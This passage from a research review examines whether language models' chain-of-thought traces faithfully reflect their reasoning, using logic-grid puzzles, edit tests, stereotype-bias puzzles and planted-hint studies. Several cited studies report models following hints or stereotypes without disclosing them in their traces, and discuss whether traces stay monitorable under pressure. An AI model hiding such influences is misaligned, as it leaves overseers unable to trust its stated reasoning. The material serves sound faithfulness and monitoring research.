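A sound trace also doesn't show that the model used it. In about 8% of its attempts, the maze network trained without loops wrote a legal search but then gave a different path from the one the search had found, so it can't simply have been copying the path from its trace. When the path and the search agree, the network may have copied the path from the trace or worked it out separately, as the networks trained on swapped traces had to do.

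## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Experimenters test whether a model used its written reasoning by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the reasoning short, reworded it and inserted mistakes. Researchers have since also given one model's reasoning to other models and measured the influence of single sentences.

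| Test | What the experimenter does | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts the trace and forces an answer | Whether the model needed the text after the cut |
| Corruption | Puts a mistake into one step | Whether the false content spreads to later steps |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the trace but keeps its meaning | Whether the exact wording matters |
| Transfer | Gives the trace to another model | What a reader can get from the text |
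| Influence scoring | Removes one sentence at a time | Which later sentences become less likely without it |

An influence that the trace never mentions, such as a hint in the prompt, can escape all five tests.

### Cutting the trace short

Suppose a model working on the three-house puzzle has written only "milk is in house 3" when the experimenter ends the trace and asks for the grid. If the grid is right, the model didn't need the rest of the trace. But it may not have solved the whole puzzle by then, because it could have worked out Eric's house while filling in the grid. If the grid is wrong, either the model needed the later text or the interruption itself caused the error.

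Logic-grid puzzles allow a finer version of this test because the experimenter can score each cell separately. If a model is accurate on the cells it has already written but only guesses at the others, it is probably reading its answer from the written steps. If it is equally accurate on both, it either had the solution before writing it down or could work it out quickly.

### Putting the milk in house 1

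For a corruption test, the experimenter could change "milk is in house 3" to "milk is in house 1", delete everything after it, and let the model continue. The responses below are hypothetical:

| What the model writes next | Final grid | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "So Eric is in house 1, by clue 2." | wrong | It used the edited step. |
| "So Eric is in house 1. But the cook must live to his left, so that can't be right." | right | It used the step, then found the contradiction. |
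| "Wait, clue 4 needs a house to the left of the milk." | right | It read the step and rechecked the clues. |
| "Eric is in house 3." | right | It ignored the step, or rechecked the clues without writing so. |
| A jumbled grid with water in two houses | wrong | The edit disrupted it. |

An experimenter who scored only the final grid would treat the second, third and fourth responses alike and might conclude that the model ignored its text in all three. This recovery confound affects every logic-grid puzzle. Because the puzzle has only one solution, its clues contradict any false cell, so a model that keeps reading them can always find the mistake.

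Hiding clues 4 and 6 from the model after the edit would help separate the explanations, because only those two clues rule out milk in house 1 or house 2. The false step would then be consistent with everything the model could still read, and clue 2 would put Eric in house 1. If the model still put him in house 3, it would probably be using a result it had stored earlier. If it moved him to house 1 after getting the grid right with all the clues visible, it had probably rechecked the clues in that earlier run.

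Deleting the clues from the prompt and rerunning the whole text would also erase anything the network had worked out from them. To avoid this, the experimenter would have to keep the earlier activations and block only further access to the clues. Even then, the activations might contain a copy of clue 4, and the trace might restate it.

### How reasoning models respond to inserted errors

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the traces of nine open reasoning models on 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved. Some of the logic problems involve putting seven objects in order from clues, much like a logic-grid puzzle with a single attribute. Others involve tracking shuffled objects, matching brackets or judging arguments. The results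 for all the logic tasks are reported together.

They interrupted each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes:

- a correct next step from another model;
- a paraphrase of the trace so far;
- random characters;
- a passage from Wikipedia;
- a wrong reasoning step;
- an invented mathematical fact;
- the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic.

The model then continued its own trace eight times. The researchers counted the model as having recovered if at least five continuations gave the right answer.

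Most models nearly always recovered from changes to their written steps. Recovery was less common after early changes than after late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

The inserted text rarely changed the answer, but it did change what the models wrote next. After the invented fact, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. For eight of the nine models, a wrong step lengthened the trace by 9% to 32% on average. Because every model could already solve every problem, each could recover by starting again.

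Models don't always recheck their written steps against the prompt. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B a list of invented facts of the form "The r of X is Y" and had it follow a chain of two to six of them, writing one numbered step for each. When they replaced the name in one step with a different name, the model continued from the false name and gave the matching wrong answer in 88.2% of cases, even though the fact that contradicted the edit was still in the prompt. The rigid format probably left the model little room to correct itself, while the reasoning models above could write at any length.

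The lookup task also makes wrong answers easier to interpret than the milk example does. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane arranged the facts so that each false name led to one particular wrong answer, which let them distinguish a model that followed the edit from one that made some other error. In the milk example, no valid grid has milk in house 1, so an experimenter could predict where the model would put Eric but not how it would fill in the rest of the grid.

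### Whether late steps matter less

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a step's influence depends on its place in the trace. They gave three ordinary instruction-following models three tasks: finding the next closing bracket in a sequence, reasoning about invented categories ("Every wumpus is a zumpus"), and school arithmetic. None of the tasks was a grid puzzle. They corrupted one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", removed all the steps after it, and measured the model's confidence in the correct answer.

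Confidence here is the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the best wrong one, divided by a constant for each model. If this gap is *c* with the clean trace and *c*′ with the corrupted one, the influence score is

100 × (*c* − *c*′) / |*c*|.

When the model's answer is right with the clean trace, a score of 0 means the corruption had no effect, 100 means it removed the whole gap, and a negative score means the model became more confident. The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the step where corruption did most damage:

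| Model | Brackets (12 steps) | Categories (16 steps) | Arithmetic (8 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0 (step 11) | 20.6 (step 16) | 96.7 (step 6) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.5 (step 11) | 84.3 (step 16) | 96.1 (step 5) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.5 (step 9) | −52.5 (step 11) | 61.5 (step 6) |

Ye and colleagues conclude that a step's influence peaks at a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through the written steps, after which further steps contribute little or do harm. Their table doesn't show this consistently. Only three of the nine peaks fall in that range, all at 75%. On the category task, two of the models were most sensitive to the last step, so their results can't show a decline after the peak.

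The design also makes the effect of a step's position hard to interpret, because corrupting step 3 removes nearly all the remaining reasoning, while corrupting step 15 removes almost none. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score could mean either that the model relies little on that step or that the earlier steps were already enough. They suggest replacing only that step and keeping the rest. The models generated at most 30 tokens, so they apparently read traces supplied to them instead of writing their own.

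Gemma's score was negative. It answered 99% of the category questions correctly, yet became more confident when Ye and colleagues corrupted and cut its trace. This is good evidence that it didn't need those steps. Ye and colleagues infer that Gemma had already computed the answer and that the trace interfered, but their confidence measure can't show how Gemma reached the answer.

The results are even harder to apply to logic-grid puzzles, because their steps don't form a single chain. In the three-house puzzle, placing gardening doesn't depend on knowing Arnold's house, so that step could appear at more than one point in the trace. A late step may have little effect on the other cells and still determine the value of the cell it fills.

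### Changing the words but not the meaning

A paraphrase test would detect a model that stores information in its choice of words. If the model used "milk is in house 3" and "the third house has milk" to encode different information, replacing one with the other could change its answer, even though both mean the same thing to a human reader.

In the study by von Recum and colleagues, paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. They had another language model reword everything up to the chosen point, then compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to check that the meaning hadn't changed. The drop was usually small, but it is surprising that rewording lowered accuracy more than a false statement did.

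They attribute it to the loss of expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". About 15% of sentences in unedited traces expressed doubt, compared with about 7% in the paraphrased passages. The model then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in about 8% of the sentences that followed. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter traces, though the other two wrote far longer ones. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after an early paraphrase raised the models' recovery rate by 3 percentage points.

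So the wording mattered, but probably because it affected how carefully the model continued, not because it contained a hidden code. An experimenter could test for a code by paraphrasing a complete trace and forcing an immediate answer, so that the model had no chance to adopt the new style.

### Giving the trace to another model

Cheng and colleagues tested what other models can get from a trace. Three stronger models, the providers, each wrote one trace per puzzle. Four weaker models, the receivers, then solved the same puzzle with part or all of that trace in front of them. The figures are the shares of ZebraLogic puzzles that each model solved with its own full trace:

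| Role | Model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 96.04% |
| Provider | Qwen3-4B | 90.21% |
| Provider | GPT-OSS-20B | 79.58% |
| Receiver | Qwen3-1.7B | 61.88% |
| Receiver | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.58% |
| Receiver | SmolLM3-3B | 10.21% |
| Receiver | Qwen3-0.6B | 8.12% |

They divided each trace at sentence boundaries into ten parts of roughly equal length and gave the receiver the first part, then the first two, and so on. In one version, the receiver had to answer immediately. In the other, it could continue reasoning from where the text stopped.

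Across all twelve pairs and both versions, receivers given a complete trace came within an average of 3.63 percentage points of the provider. Some of the remaining gap came from answers in the wrong format. A model that solves 8% of the puzzles alone can therefore do nearly as well as one that solves 90% if it is given the better model's complete trace.

Partial traces show what the receivers were using. Cheng and colleagues recorded when each receiver first got a puzzle right, and had a language model find the first point at which the trace stated the complete solution and the first mention of each correct cell:

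| | Forced answer | Free to continue |
|---|---|---|
| First successes before the full solution appears | 40.1% | 77.1% |
| Correct cells already stated, on average | 82.8% | 37.7% |

Two-fifths of the forced successes came before the full solution was in the text, but the receivers may have had little left to deduce internally. A solution counted as complete only if the trace gave it in one continuous statement, so a trace that had placed every cell in separate sentences would not yet qualify. Also, 82.8% of the cells can be enough to determine the rest without any clues. In a puzzle with six houses, five drinks determine the sixth because every house has a different drink, so 30 well-chosen cells out of 36 (83%) fix the whole grid.

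Receivers that could continue needed much less, and used the given cells as a starting point for their own reasoning. The 37.7% average may include puzzles that a receiver could have solved unaided, which would lower it. A first success can also be luck, since a receiver that is right after four parts may be wrong after five.

The contrast was sharper in competition mathematics. When receivers were forced to answer without continuing, only 5.5% of first successes came before the trace had stated the answer, compared with 88.1% when they could continue. Each answer in those problems is a single integer, which a trace often reveals all at once, while a puzzle trace reveals its solution cell by cell.

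The end of the trace added little to accuracy. Cheng and colleagues simulated stopping the provider once two receivers had given the same answer at two successive cuts. When receivers could continue reasoning, this stopping rule used 82% of the provider's ZebraLogic text and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

These tests measure what the text contains. The receiver gets none of the provider's activations, so its success can't show how the provider reached the answer. A provider that had solved the whole grid before it started writing would help receivers just as much as one that solved it while writing. A model could also depend on text that doesn't help a receiver, for example if it did its computation while writing a row of dots.

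Transfer is evidence against the possibility that the providers' puzzle traces work mainly as a private code. If they did, models from other families could hardly have used them so well, so the cells have roughly the same meaning for a receiving model as for a human reader.

A short piece of a trace has much less effect. In another test by von Recum and colleagues, one model continued another's trace after an edit at the 30% mark. Recovery at that stage depended mainly on which model continued the trace. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% to 99% of problems whichever model had written the beginning, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered on 65% to 68%.

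### Scoring every sentence

The remaining approach gives each sentence a number. *LIFT* (2025), a method for training models to rely on their steps, defines the influence of step *i* on answer *a* as

log P(*a* | question, trace) − log P(*a* | question, trace with step *i* replaced).

A positive score means the original step made the answer more likely. The answer stays fixed and the model writes nothing new, so it can't make up for the changed step in later text. But the score measures only the effect on the final answer, so it can miss a step that mattered because a later step needed it.

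Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, score the influence of every part of the text on every later part. Their method, AttriCoT, works like this:

1. Split the prompt at line breaks and the output at blank lines. If there are more than 100 pieces of reasoning, merge some of them.
2. Remove one piece and run the model over the text that remains.
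3. Record how likely each later piece still is, as the average log-probability of its tokens.
4. Do this for every piece, then fit a linear formula that predicts the likelihood of each piece from which earlier ones are present.

The fitted weights are the influence scores. In the standard version, which removes one piece at a time, each weight is how much the log-probability fell when that piece was removed. If removing "milk is in house 3" lowered the average log-probability per token of "Eric is in house 3" by 2, that statement would be about seven times less likely per token. A second version also removes pairs. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of pieces, because one run scores all the later text.

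Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with two alternatives. *Thought Anchors*, a method by Bogdan and colleagues, also removes one piece at a time, but measures how far the model's whole set of next-token probabilities shifts. The other was to ask a language model which earlier pieces mattered most. To judge the rankings, they removed up to 20% of the earlier pieces, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how quickly the later text became unlikely. Higher numbers are better:

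| ZebraLogic | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT, single removals | 277.1 | 347.6 | 174.2 | 291.7 |
| Thought Anchors | 273.7 | 335.3 | 173.7 | 292.4 |
| Best ranking by a prompted model | 211.2 | 167.7 | 102.9 | 156.2 |

AttriCoT's lead on these puzzles is small, and *Thought Anchors* is slightly ahead on Qwen3-8B. The evaluation also suits AttriCoT because both remove text and measure log-probability. Language models prompted to read a trace and name the important steps did much worse than either removal method, so a step that looks important may not be the one that made the later text likely.

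The scores can understate how much a model relies on a result that its trace repeats. If a model has written "milk is in house 3" three times, removing one copy may change nothing, so all three get low scores even though the model needs at least one. Removing two copies at a time would not fix this, because one would remain. Reasoning models often restate their results, so a low score for a step is weak evidence that the model ignored that step.

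On ZebraLogic, the prompt's influence was high at the start of the output, fell, and rose again past the middle. Wei and colleagues suggest that models go back to the problem to check a solution, though they haven't yet confirmed this. If they are right, models reread the clues even without an inserted mistake, which makes the recovery confound more serious. A step's average influence on what followed was roughly level through the middle and rose near the end for two of the four models, so the scores don't show a general decline late in the trace.

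Wei and colleagues ran 620 items from a multiple-choice version of ZebraLogic, in which models pick an answer option instead of completing a grid. They kept the 564 items on which all four models finished reasoning within the token limit, which probably favours shorter traces. The sample still includes puzzles with up to 36 cells, but it leaves out the cases where a model reasoned longest, and models may depend on the written steps differently there.

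### Edits the model would never have written

A common objection to these tests is that an edited trace is unlike what the model writes itself. A model that has just ruled out house 1 for milk would rarely write "milk is in house 1" next. Its response to the edit may therefore show how it handles strange text rather than how it normally uses its own written steps.

There is good evidence that models notice when inserted text isn't their own. Von Recum and colleagues found that models expressed doubt more often even after a correct step from another model. This added doubt could make models look better at catching mistakes than they are. In the ARBOR study, Qwen3-8B left most of its own infeasible derivations on ZebraLogic unchecked. The models and tasks differ across these studies, but near-perfect recovery from planted errors doesn't imply that a model finds its own errors.

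One remedy is to make the edits less conspicuous. Ye and colleagues rejected corrupted traces that differed from the originals by more than two tokens, or to which the model assigned a much lower probability. This removes odd phrasing, but some fluent false statements may still be ones the model would never generate.

Another method is to let the model write the alternatives. In *Project Ariadne* (2026), a framework for auditing AI agents, the experimenter replaces a step with a contradictory one and the agent regenerates everything after it, but the agent does not write the replacement step. *Thought Branches* restarts the model at different points in its own trace and compares the answers it reaches. Wei and colleagues describe this as the more resource-intensive approach.

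The experimenter would stop the model just before it writes milk's house number, then sample that number many times. The preceding text and the network's state would be the same each time, so a difference in Eric's house could come only from the sampled number and the randomness of later sampling. Separate runs would be harder to interpret, because an error in processing clue 6 could misplace both milk and Eric. But if the model gives house 3 a very high probability, it will almost never write another number, so the method gives the least information about steps where one option is much more likely than the rest.

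Activation patching changes a model's internal state while leaving the visible text unchanged. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced the internal state at a written step with the state from a run containing a different name. At their main layer, the answer changed to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they patched a random position. Editing the text changed it in 88.2% of cases, and they conclude that text edits lead to overestimates of how much the model depends on its written steps.

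That may be partly true, but patching is also imperfect. When they patched the original fact in the prompt, which should determine the answer, only 83% of answers changed. Either way, Qwen3-4B clearly used most of its written steps. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B used fewer, and its rate fell from 68% on two-step chains to 30% on six-step ones. Wei and colleagues cite earlier evidence from Lanham and colleagues that larger models may rely less on their stated reasoning. The two results need not conflict. A larger model can skip the text on problems it can solve without it, but a chain of six lookups is harder to solve that way.

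### Testing only the puzzles a model solves

Many of these experiments include only problems that the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show how this can change the result. Let *A* be 1 when the model responds to an edit as it should and 0 otherwise, and let *C* be 1 when its original answer was correct. The difference between the rate among correct answers and the rate among all answers is exactly

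Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to occur together.

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles, and it responds properly to the edit on 60 of the 80 it solves but only 5 of the 20 it fails. Its rate of proper response is then 75% on the solved puzzles and 65% on all of them. The covariance between solving a puzzle and responding properly is 0.60 − 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.08, and dividing this by the solve rate, 0.80, gives the 10-point difference.

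Pan and Pan measured the gap on arithmetic problems in which each result feeds into later ones. It was positive for all four models they tested, and was 7.4 percentage points for GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8% of that gap, and the rest is unexplained.

They recommend scoring every attempt when a program can compute the right response to an edit, as it often can for logic-grid puzzles. For example, once the experimenter has hidden clues 4 and 6, a solver can compute that milk in house 1 puts Eric there too, whether or not the model's original grid was correct.

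## Influences on the answer that the steps do not mention

A model can use every step it writes and still leave out something that affected its answer, such as a user's remark that Eric probably lives at the far end. To test for this, an experimenter changes the suspected influence without changing the logic of the clues, then checks whether the answer changes and whether the trace mentions the influence. For example, the remark could become "Eric probably lives in the first house". If the model changes its answer to put Eric in house 1 but doesn't mention the remark, its trace is incomplete.

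The wording of the clues can also influence the answer. A solver treats names as arbitrary labels, so changing Eric to Erica throughout the puzzle changes only that name in the solution. A language model, however, may associate the two names with different drinks and hobbies.

### Puzzles that fit or contradict a stereotype

Jahara, Dredze and Levy (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* with 6,048 puzzles, called PRIME. The puzzles have people instead of houses and come in sets of three with the same logical structure. In one set, Nicholas and Tara each have a decoration and a favourite Norse god. In the solution to the stereotypical version, Nicholas has an action movie poster and Tara has fairy lights. The anti-stereotypical version swaps them. Neutral versions replace the names with "Person A" and "Person B".

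There are 504 sets at each of four sizes, with two or four people and two or three attributes besides the name. The five models were ordinary ones from 2024, and the standard prompt asked for the grid alone. These are the percentages of the smallest puzzles solved:

| Model and prompt | Stereotypical | Neutral | Anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.3 | 56.0 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.5 | 51.4 | 40.1 |
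| Mixtral-8x22B | 55.8 | 40.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 35.7 | 23.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, told to be unbiased | 56.6 | 48.0 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, writing steps | 71.0 | 73.8 | 68.1 |

Each of these puzzles has only four possible grids, so random guessing would solve 25% of them. At the largest size, no model solved more than 0.6% of any version. Jahara and colleagues therefore also counted how many swaps it would take to correct each column.

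With two people, the stereotyped column has only two possible arrangements, so random guessing would get it wrong half the time. On the two-person puzzles with three attributes, the five models got it wrong in 55% to 65% of the anti-stereotypical versions, 23% to 32% of the stereotypical ones and 39% to 45% of the neutral ones. Weak deduction alone does not easily explain error rates above 50%. A model that sometimes deduced the column and otherwise usually guessed by stereotype would produce roughly these results.

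Two further results point to gender as the cause. The gap between versions was small in columns without gender associations, such as dinosaurs or weather. The gap widened when labels such as "Man 1" and "Woman 1" replaced the names. For Llama-3.1-70B on the largest puzzles, it rose from 0.32 swaps to 0.59.

The design has two weaknesses. A language model put each version's clues into English separately, so the wording sometimes differs between versions, and that model could have made more mistakes with anti-stereotypical clues. Each model also attempted each puzzle only once. Neither weakness seems likely to explain a gap that appears in all five models and grows when gender is explicit.

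Asking Llama-3.1-70B to think step by step narrowed the gap at every puzzle size, by an average of 56.2%. The gap fell from 0.17 swaps to 0.03 on the smallest puzzles and from 0.32 to 0.17 on the largest. It narrowed partly because the model made fewer mistakes overall, but the mistakes also became more balanced. On the smallest puzzles, the share of wrong pairings that matched the stereotype fell from about 62% to 53%.

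The other remedy was to open the prompt by telling the model it was an unbiased person who doesn't discriminate. Jahara and colleagues write that this reduced bias on the smallest puzzles, but their figures show the gap growing there, from 0.17 swaps to 0.21. It also grew at the two middle sizes and stayed the same at the largest.

### What the puzzle traces leave out

Jahara and colleagues don't count how often the traces mention gender, so their experiment measures the influence without measuring how often the model disclosed it. They do print a few traces, including one for the anti-stereotypical puzzle about Nicholas and Tara. It has three clues:

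1. Tara has either fairy lights or an action movie poster.
2. The person with fairy lights does not worship Astrilde.
3. Of Nicholas and the person who worships Astrilde, one has fairy lights and the other has the poster.

By clue 3, Nicholas does not worship Astrilde, so Tara does. By clue 2, Tara then can't have the fairy lights. Llama-3.1-70B correctly concluded that Tara worships Astrilde, and had already written that she must worship the other god, Skadi, if she has fairy lights. It then wrote that Nicholas "must have an action movie poster" and Tara "must have fairy lights". No clue supports this step, which matches a gender stereotype, and the trace never mentions gender. But an unbiased model guessing between the two options would give the same answer half the time.

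In another trace, the answer contradicts a written step, but the mismatch gives no reason to suspect that gender was involved. The puzzle is about William and Dana, and in the correct grid Dana has salad and edible plants. The trace includes the line "Dana has edible plants", but the answer gives her succulents. Plants are a neutral column, and the answer also gives Dana hot dogs, which goes against the stereotype. The trace also contradicts itself. One line pairs hot dogs with succulents and a later line gives Dana the hot dogs, so her succulents follow from those lines. The mismatch does show that the model didn't rely on every line it wrote.

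Most stereotyped answers look like ordinary mistakes when read one at a time, and a safety classifier also detected little bias. Jahara and colleagues had it check the puzzles, the grids and any written reasoning for implicit bias. It flagged at most two of the 504 puzzles in any group, all involving health conditions.

### Remembering a famous puzzle

The zebra puzzle and its solution are widely available online, so a model may recall the grid and write a derivation that doesn't mention this. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, tested for such recall with a benchmark called Mystery-Zebra. Its first part has 40 puzzles: the zebra puzzle, a similar one known as Einstein's puzzle, and 19 altered versions of each. One version only rewords the clues. Others replace one to five attributes, such as drinks with hobbies, or keep the attributes and change every value,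 such as yellow to azure. Every altered version keeps the logical structure of the original.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini got nearly every cell of the original Einstein's puzzle right. When Beyer and Reed replaced all five attributes, the two models' accuracy fell to about 20%, the same as random placement. DeepSeek-R1 did well with up to two attributes replaced but got worse with more.

R1's mistakes are the best evidence of recall. When only some attributes had changed, R1 filled in the unchanged rows perfectly and made its mistakes in the changed ones. Most clues in these puzzles link different attributes, so a model working by deduction would normally need some rows to complete the others, while a model that had memorized the published grid could fill in the unchanged rows without solving the rest.

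The open models did about as well on the altered famous puzzles as on new puzzles of the same size, so the alterations seem mainly to have removed the advantage of familiarity. This comparison helps to rule out the possibility that unfamiliar words by themselves made the altered puzzles harder. The new puzzles come from the second part of the benchmark, which has 4,250 generated puzzles in 42 sizes and 12 levels of clue difficulty.

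Even the best of the six models tested on the new puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B, got only 57% of cells right at the easiest level and 31% at the hardest. The number of values per attribute predicted accuracy much better than clue difficulty did, although the two are hard to separate because some harder clue types need larger grids.

These results are for models from early 2025 or earlier. Later reasoning models do well on ZebraLogic's randomly generated puzzles, so they don't need to have seen the solution to a famous puzzle, though they may still use it when they recognise the puzzle.

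The fall in accuracy shows that recall contributed to the original scores, but it doesn't show which traces or steps recall affected. When Beyer and Reed asked for one item at a time, the models they tested got the first two deductions right in every version, so they could evidently make some deductions without remembering the grid. Websites also publish step-by-step solutions, and a model could remember one and reproduce a valid derivation, using each line to write the next.

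### Planting a hint

In hint experiments, the experimenter adds an influence to the prompt, which makes it easier to identify if the written steps omit it. These experiments mostly use multiple-choice questions instead of grid puzzles. The model answers each question with and without a hint, and if its answer switches to the hinted option, the experimenter checks whether the written steps acknowledge the hint.

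Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models cues such as an answer attributed to an authority figure. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option and metadata containing the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

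Young tested 12 newer open models with the same six kinds of hint and found that acknowledgement rates varied widely, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final replies, so a user who reads only the reply misses most of them. The search can overcount, because a trace that contains a keyword may mention the hint without admitting to using it.

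How often models acknowledge a cue that influenced their answer depends heavily on the test. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* reports that DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time with cues such as a professor's opinion. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on the user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

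The widest contrast comes from logical puzzles. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 of them. The model acknowledged strong harmful hints in 94.6% of cases but helpful hints in fewer than 2%. One possible reason is that a harmful hint, which points to a wrong answer, conflicts with the model's own deductions and gives it something to write about, while a helpful hint fits them. It is also harder to tell whether a model used a helpful hint, since it might have reached the same answer without it. The remark that Eric lives at the far end is a helpful hint.

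A model's use of a wrong hint is easier to detect on a logic-grid puzzle than on most other tasks. Valid steps can't lead to a wrong grid, so a model that follows a wrong hint has to write a false step, skip a step, or give an answer that differs from its derivation. A solver can detect all three, but it can't detect the influence of a correct hint when the derivation is also correct.

### Hints that take work to use

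If a hint requires calculation, a model may have to write the calculation down to follow the hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested this on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model was given 60 science questions that it could usually answer correctly. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in the metadata, while a complex hint encoded the wrong answer, for instance as a sum of letter positions.

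Dhoot and colleagues measured how often a model followed a hint without acknowledging it, then subtracted how often it chose the hinted option when given no hint. For simple hints, the result ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but it almost always disclosed this in its traces. The researchers acknowledge that a model might not follow a complex hint either because it can't decode the hint or because having to reason openly makes it less likely to follow it.

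One type of hint was a small elimination puzzle, such as a statement that the answer's position is odd and at least 2, which leaves only the third of four options. Most of the models could solve these puzzles without writing anything, but they usually wrote out the reasoning anyway. For every model and every type of complex hint, the rate of following the hint without acknowledging it stayed at or below 30%. The models were not told to hide their reasoning, and Dhoot and colleagues warn that training against a monitor could change this behavior.

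A model can use a stereotype or a remembered grid, like a simple hint, without writing out any calculation. A hard puzzle may require the model to write out some deductions, but it doesn't require the model to write that it matched Tara with the fairy lights because of her name. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that all 15 models tested were more likely to write in their traces that they were following a preference if the prompt expressed it outright than if the prompt only implied it. Since a name only implies a gender, this is another reason to expect that traces won't mention the influence of names.

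METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* objects that most safety analyses don't need a trace to record everything. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests viewing a trace as a tool that helps a model remember and plan. On that view, a model doesn't need the trace to follow a simple hint, so omitting the hint doesn't discredit the deductions that the model did need to write out.

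### Training models to mention the influence

Hase and Potts turned their test of whether a trace helps to predict a model's other answers into a training method, counterfactual simulation training. With planted cues, it works like this:

1. The model answers a question with a cue in the prompt, and again without it.
2. A second model reads the first trace and predicts the answer given without the cue.
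3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace, up to ten times, until the prediction comes out right.
4. Training makes the successful traces more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

The method rewards the model for admitting a cue's influence rather than resisting it. After training, gpt-oss-120b wrote in one trace, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and then gave the answer the user had suggested. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of cue-influenced answers that the second model could detect rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement carried over to kinds of cue absent from the training data.

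Hase and Potts's method generalised poorly to cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. A combined score for detecting a cue's influence and avoiding false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. This could matter for stereotypes, which may work by making a pairing such as Nicholas and fairy lights seem unlikely. When Hase and Potts used related questions instead of planted cues, the gain in predicting answers was only about two percentage points, and on two of the four datasets the gain didn't come from the traces. They did not test grid puzzles.

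### From an average gap to a single answer

An accuracy gap between two sets of puzzles need not mean that a hidden influence decided any particular answer. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote out its steps, it solved 358 of the 504 smallest stereotypical puzzles and 343 of the anti-stereotypical ones. The net difference of 15 might mean that the names caused 15 failures, or that the model solved 65 puzzles only in the stereotypical version and 50 only in the anti-stereotypical version, in which case the difference could easily be chance. The model solved the puzzle about William and Dana only in the anti-stereotypical version.

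To test whether gender stereotypes influence the answer, an experimenter could compare two versions of a puzzle that differ only in the swapped values. A fixed template for the clues would keep the rest of the wording identical. A control version should replace Nicholas with another man's name, to show how much an irrelevant change moves the answer. The experimenter would then compare how often each version produces the stereotyped pairing, and read the traces for any mention of gender. Equal rates could still hide influences that cancel out. Whether or not the rates differ, a claim about one puzzle requires repeated runs of that puzzle.

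Detecting the names' influence takes many runs. If the model got the pairing wrong in 30% of runs of one version and 50% of runs of the other, ten runs of each could easily miss the difference, while a hundred of each would probably reveal it. Even then, if the names never prevented a mistake, they would account for only about 20 of the 50 wrong answers in the second version, and it would be impossible to identify those 20 from the answers alone.

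## Having a solver check or carry out the steps

A solver can test whether a written step follows from the clues, so several groups have combined solvers with language models. In some systems the solver solves the puzzle itself. In others it checks the model's steps as the model writes them, or scores them during training. A system can produce a correct grid, valid steps or a faithful account of the model's reasoning without achieving the other two.

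### The model translates and the solver solves

Logic-LM, a method from 2023, has a language model translate a whole problem into formal statements and then runs a solver on them. The model does no deduction, but if it mistranslates one clue, the solver works on a different puzzle.

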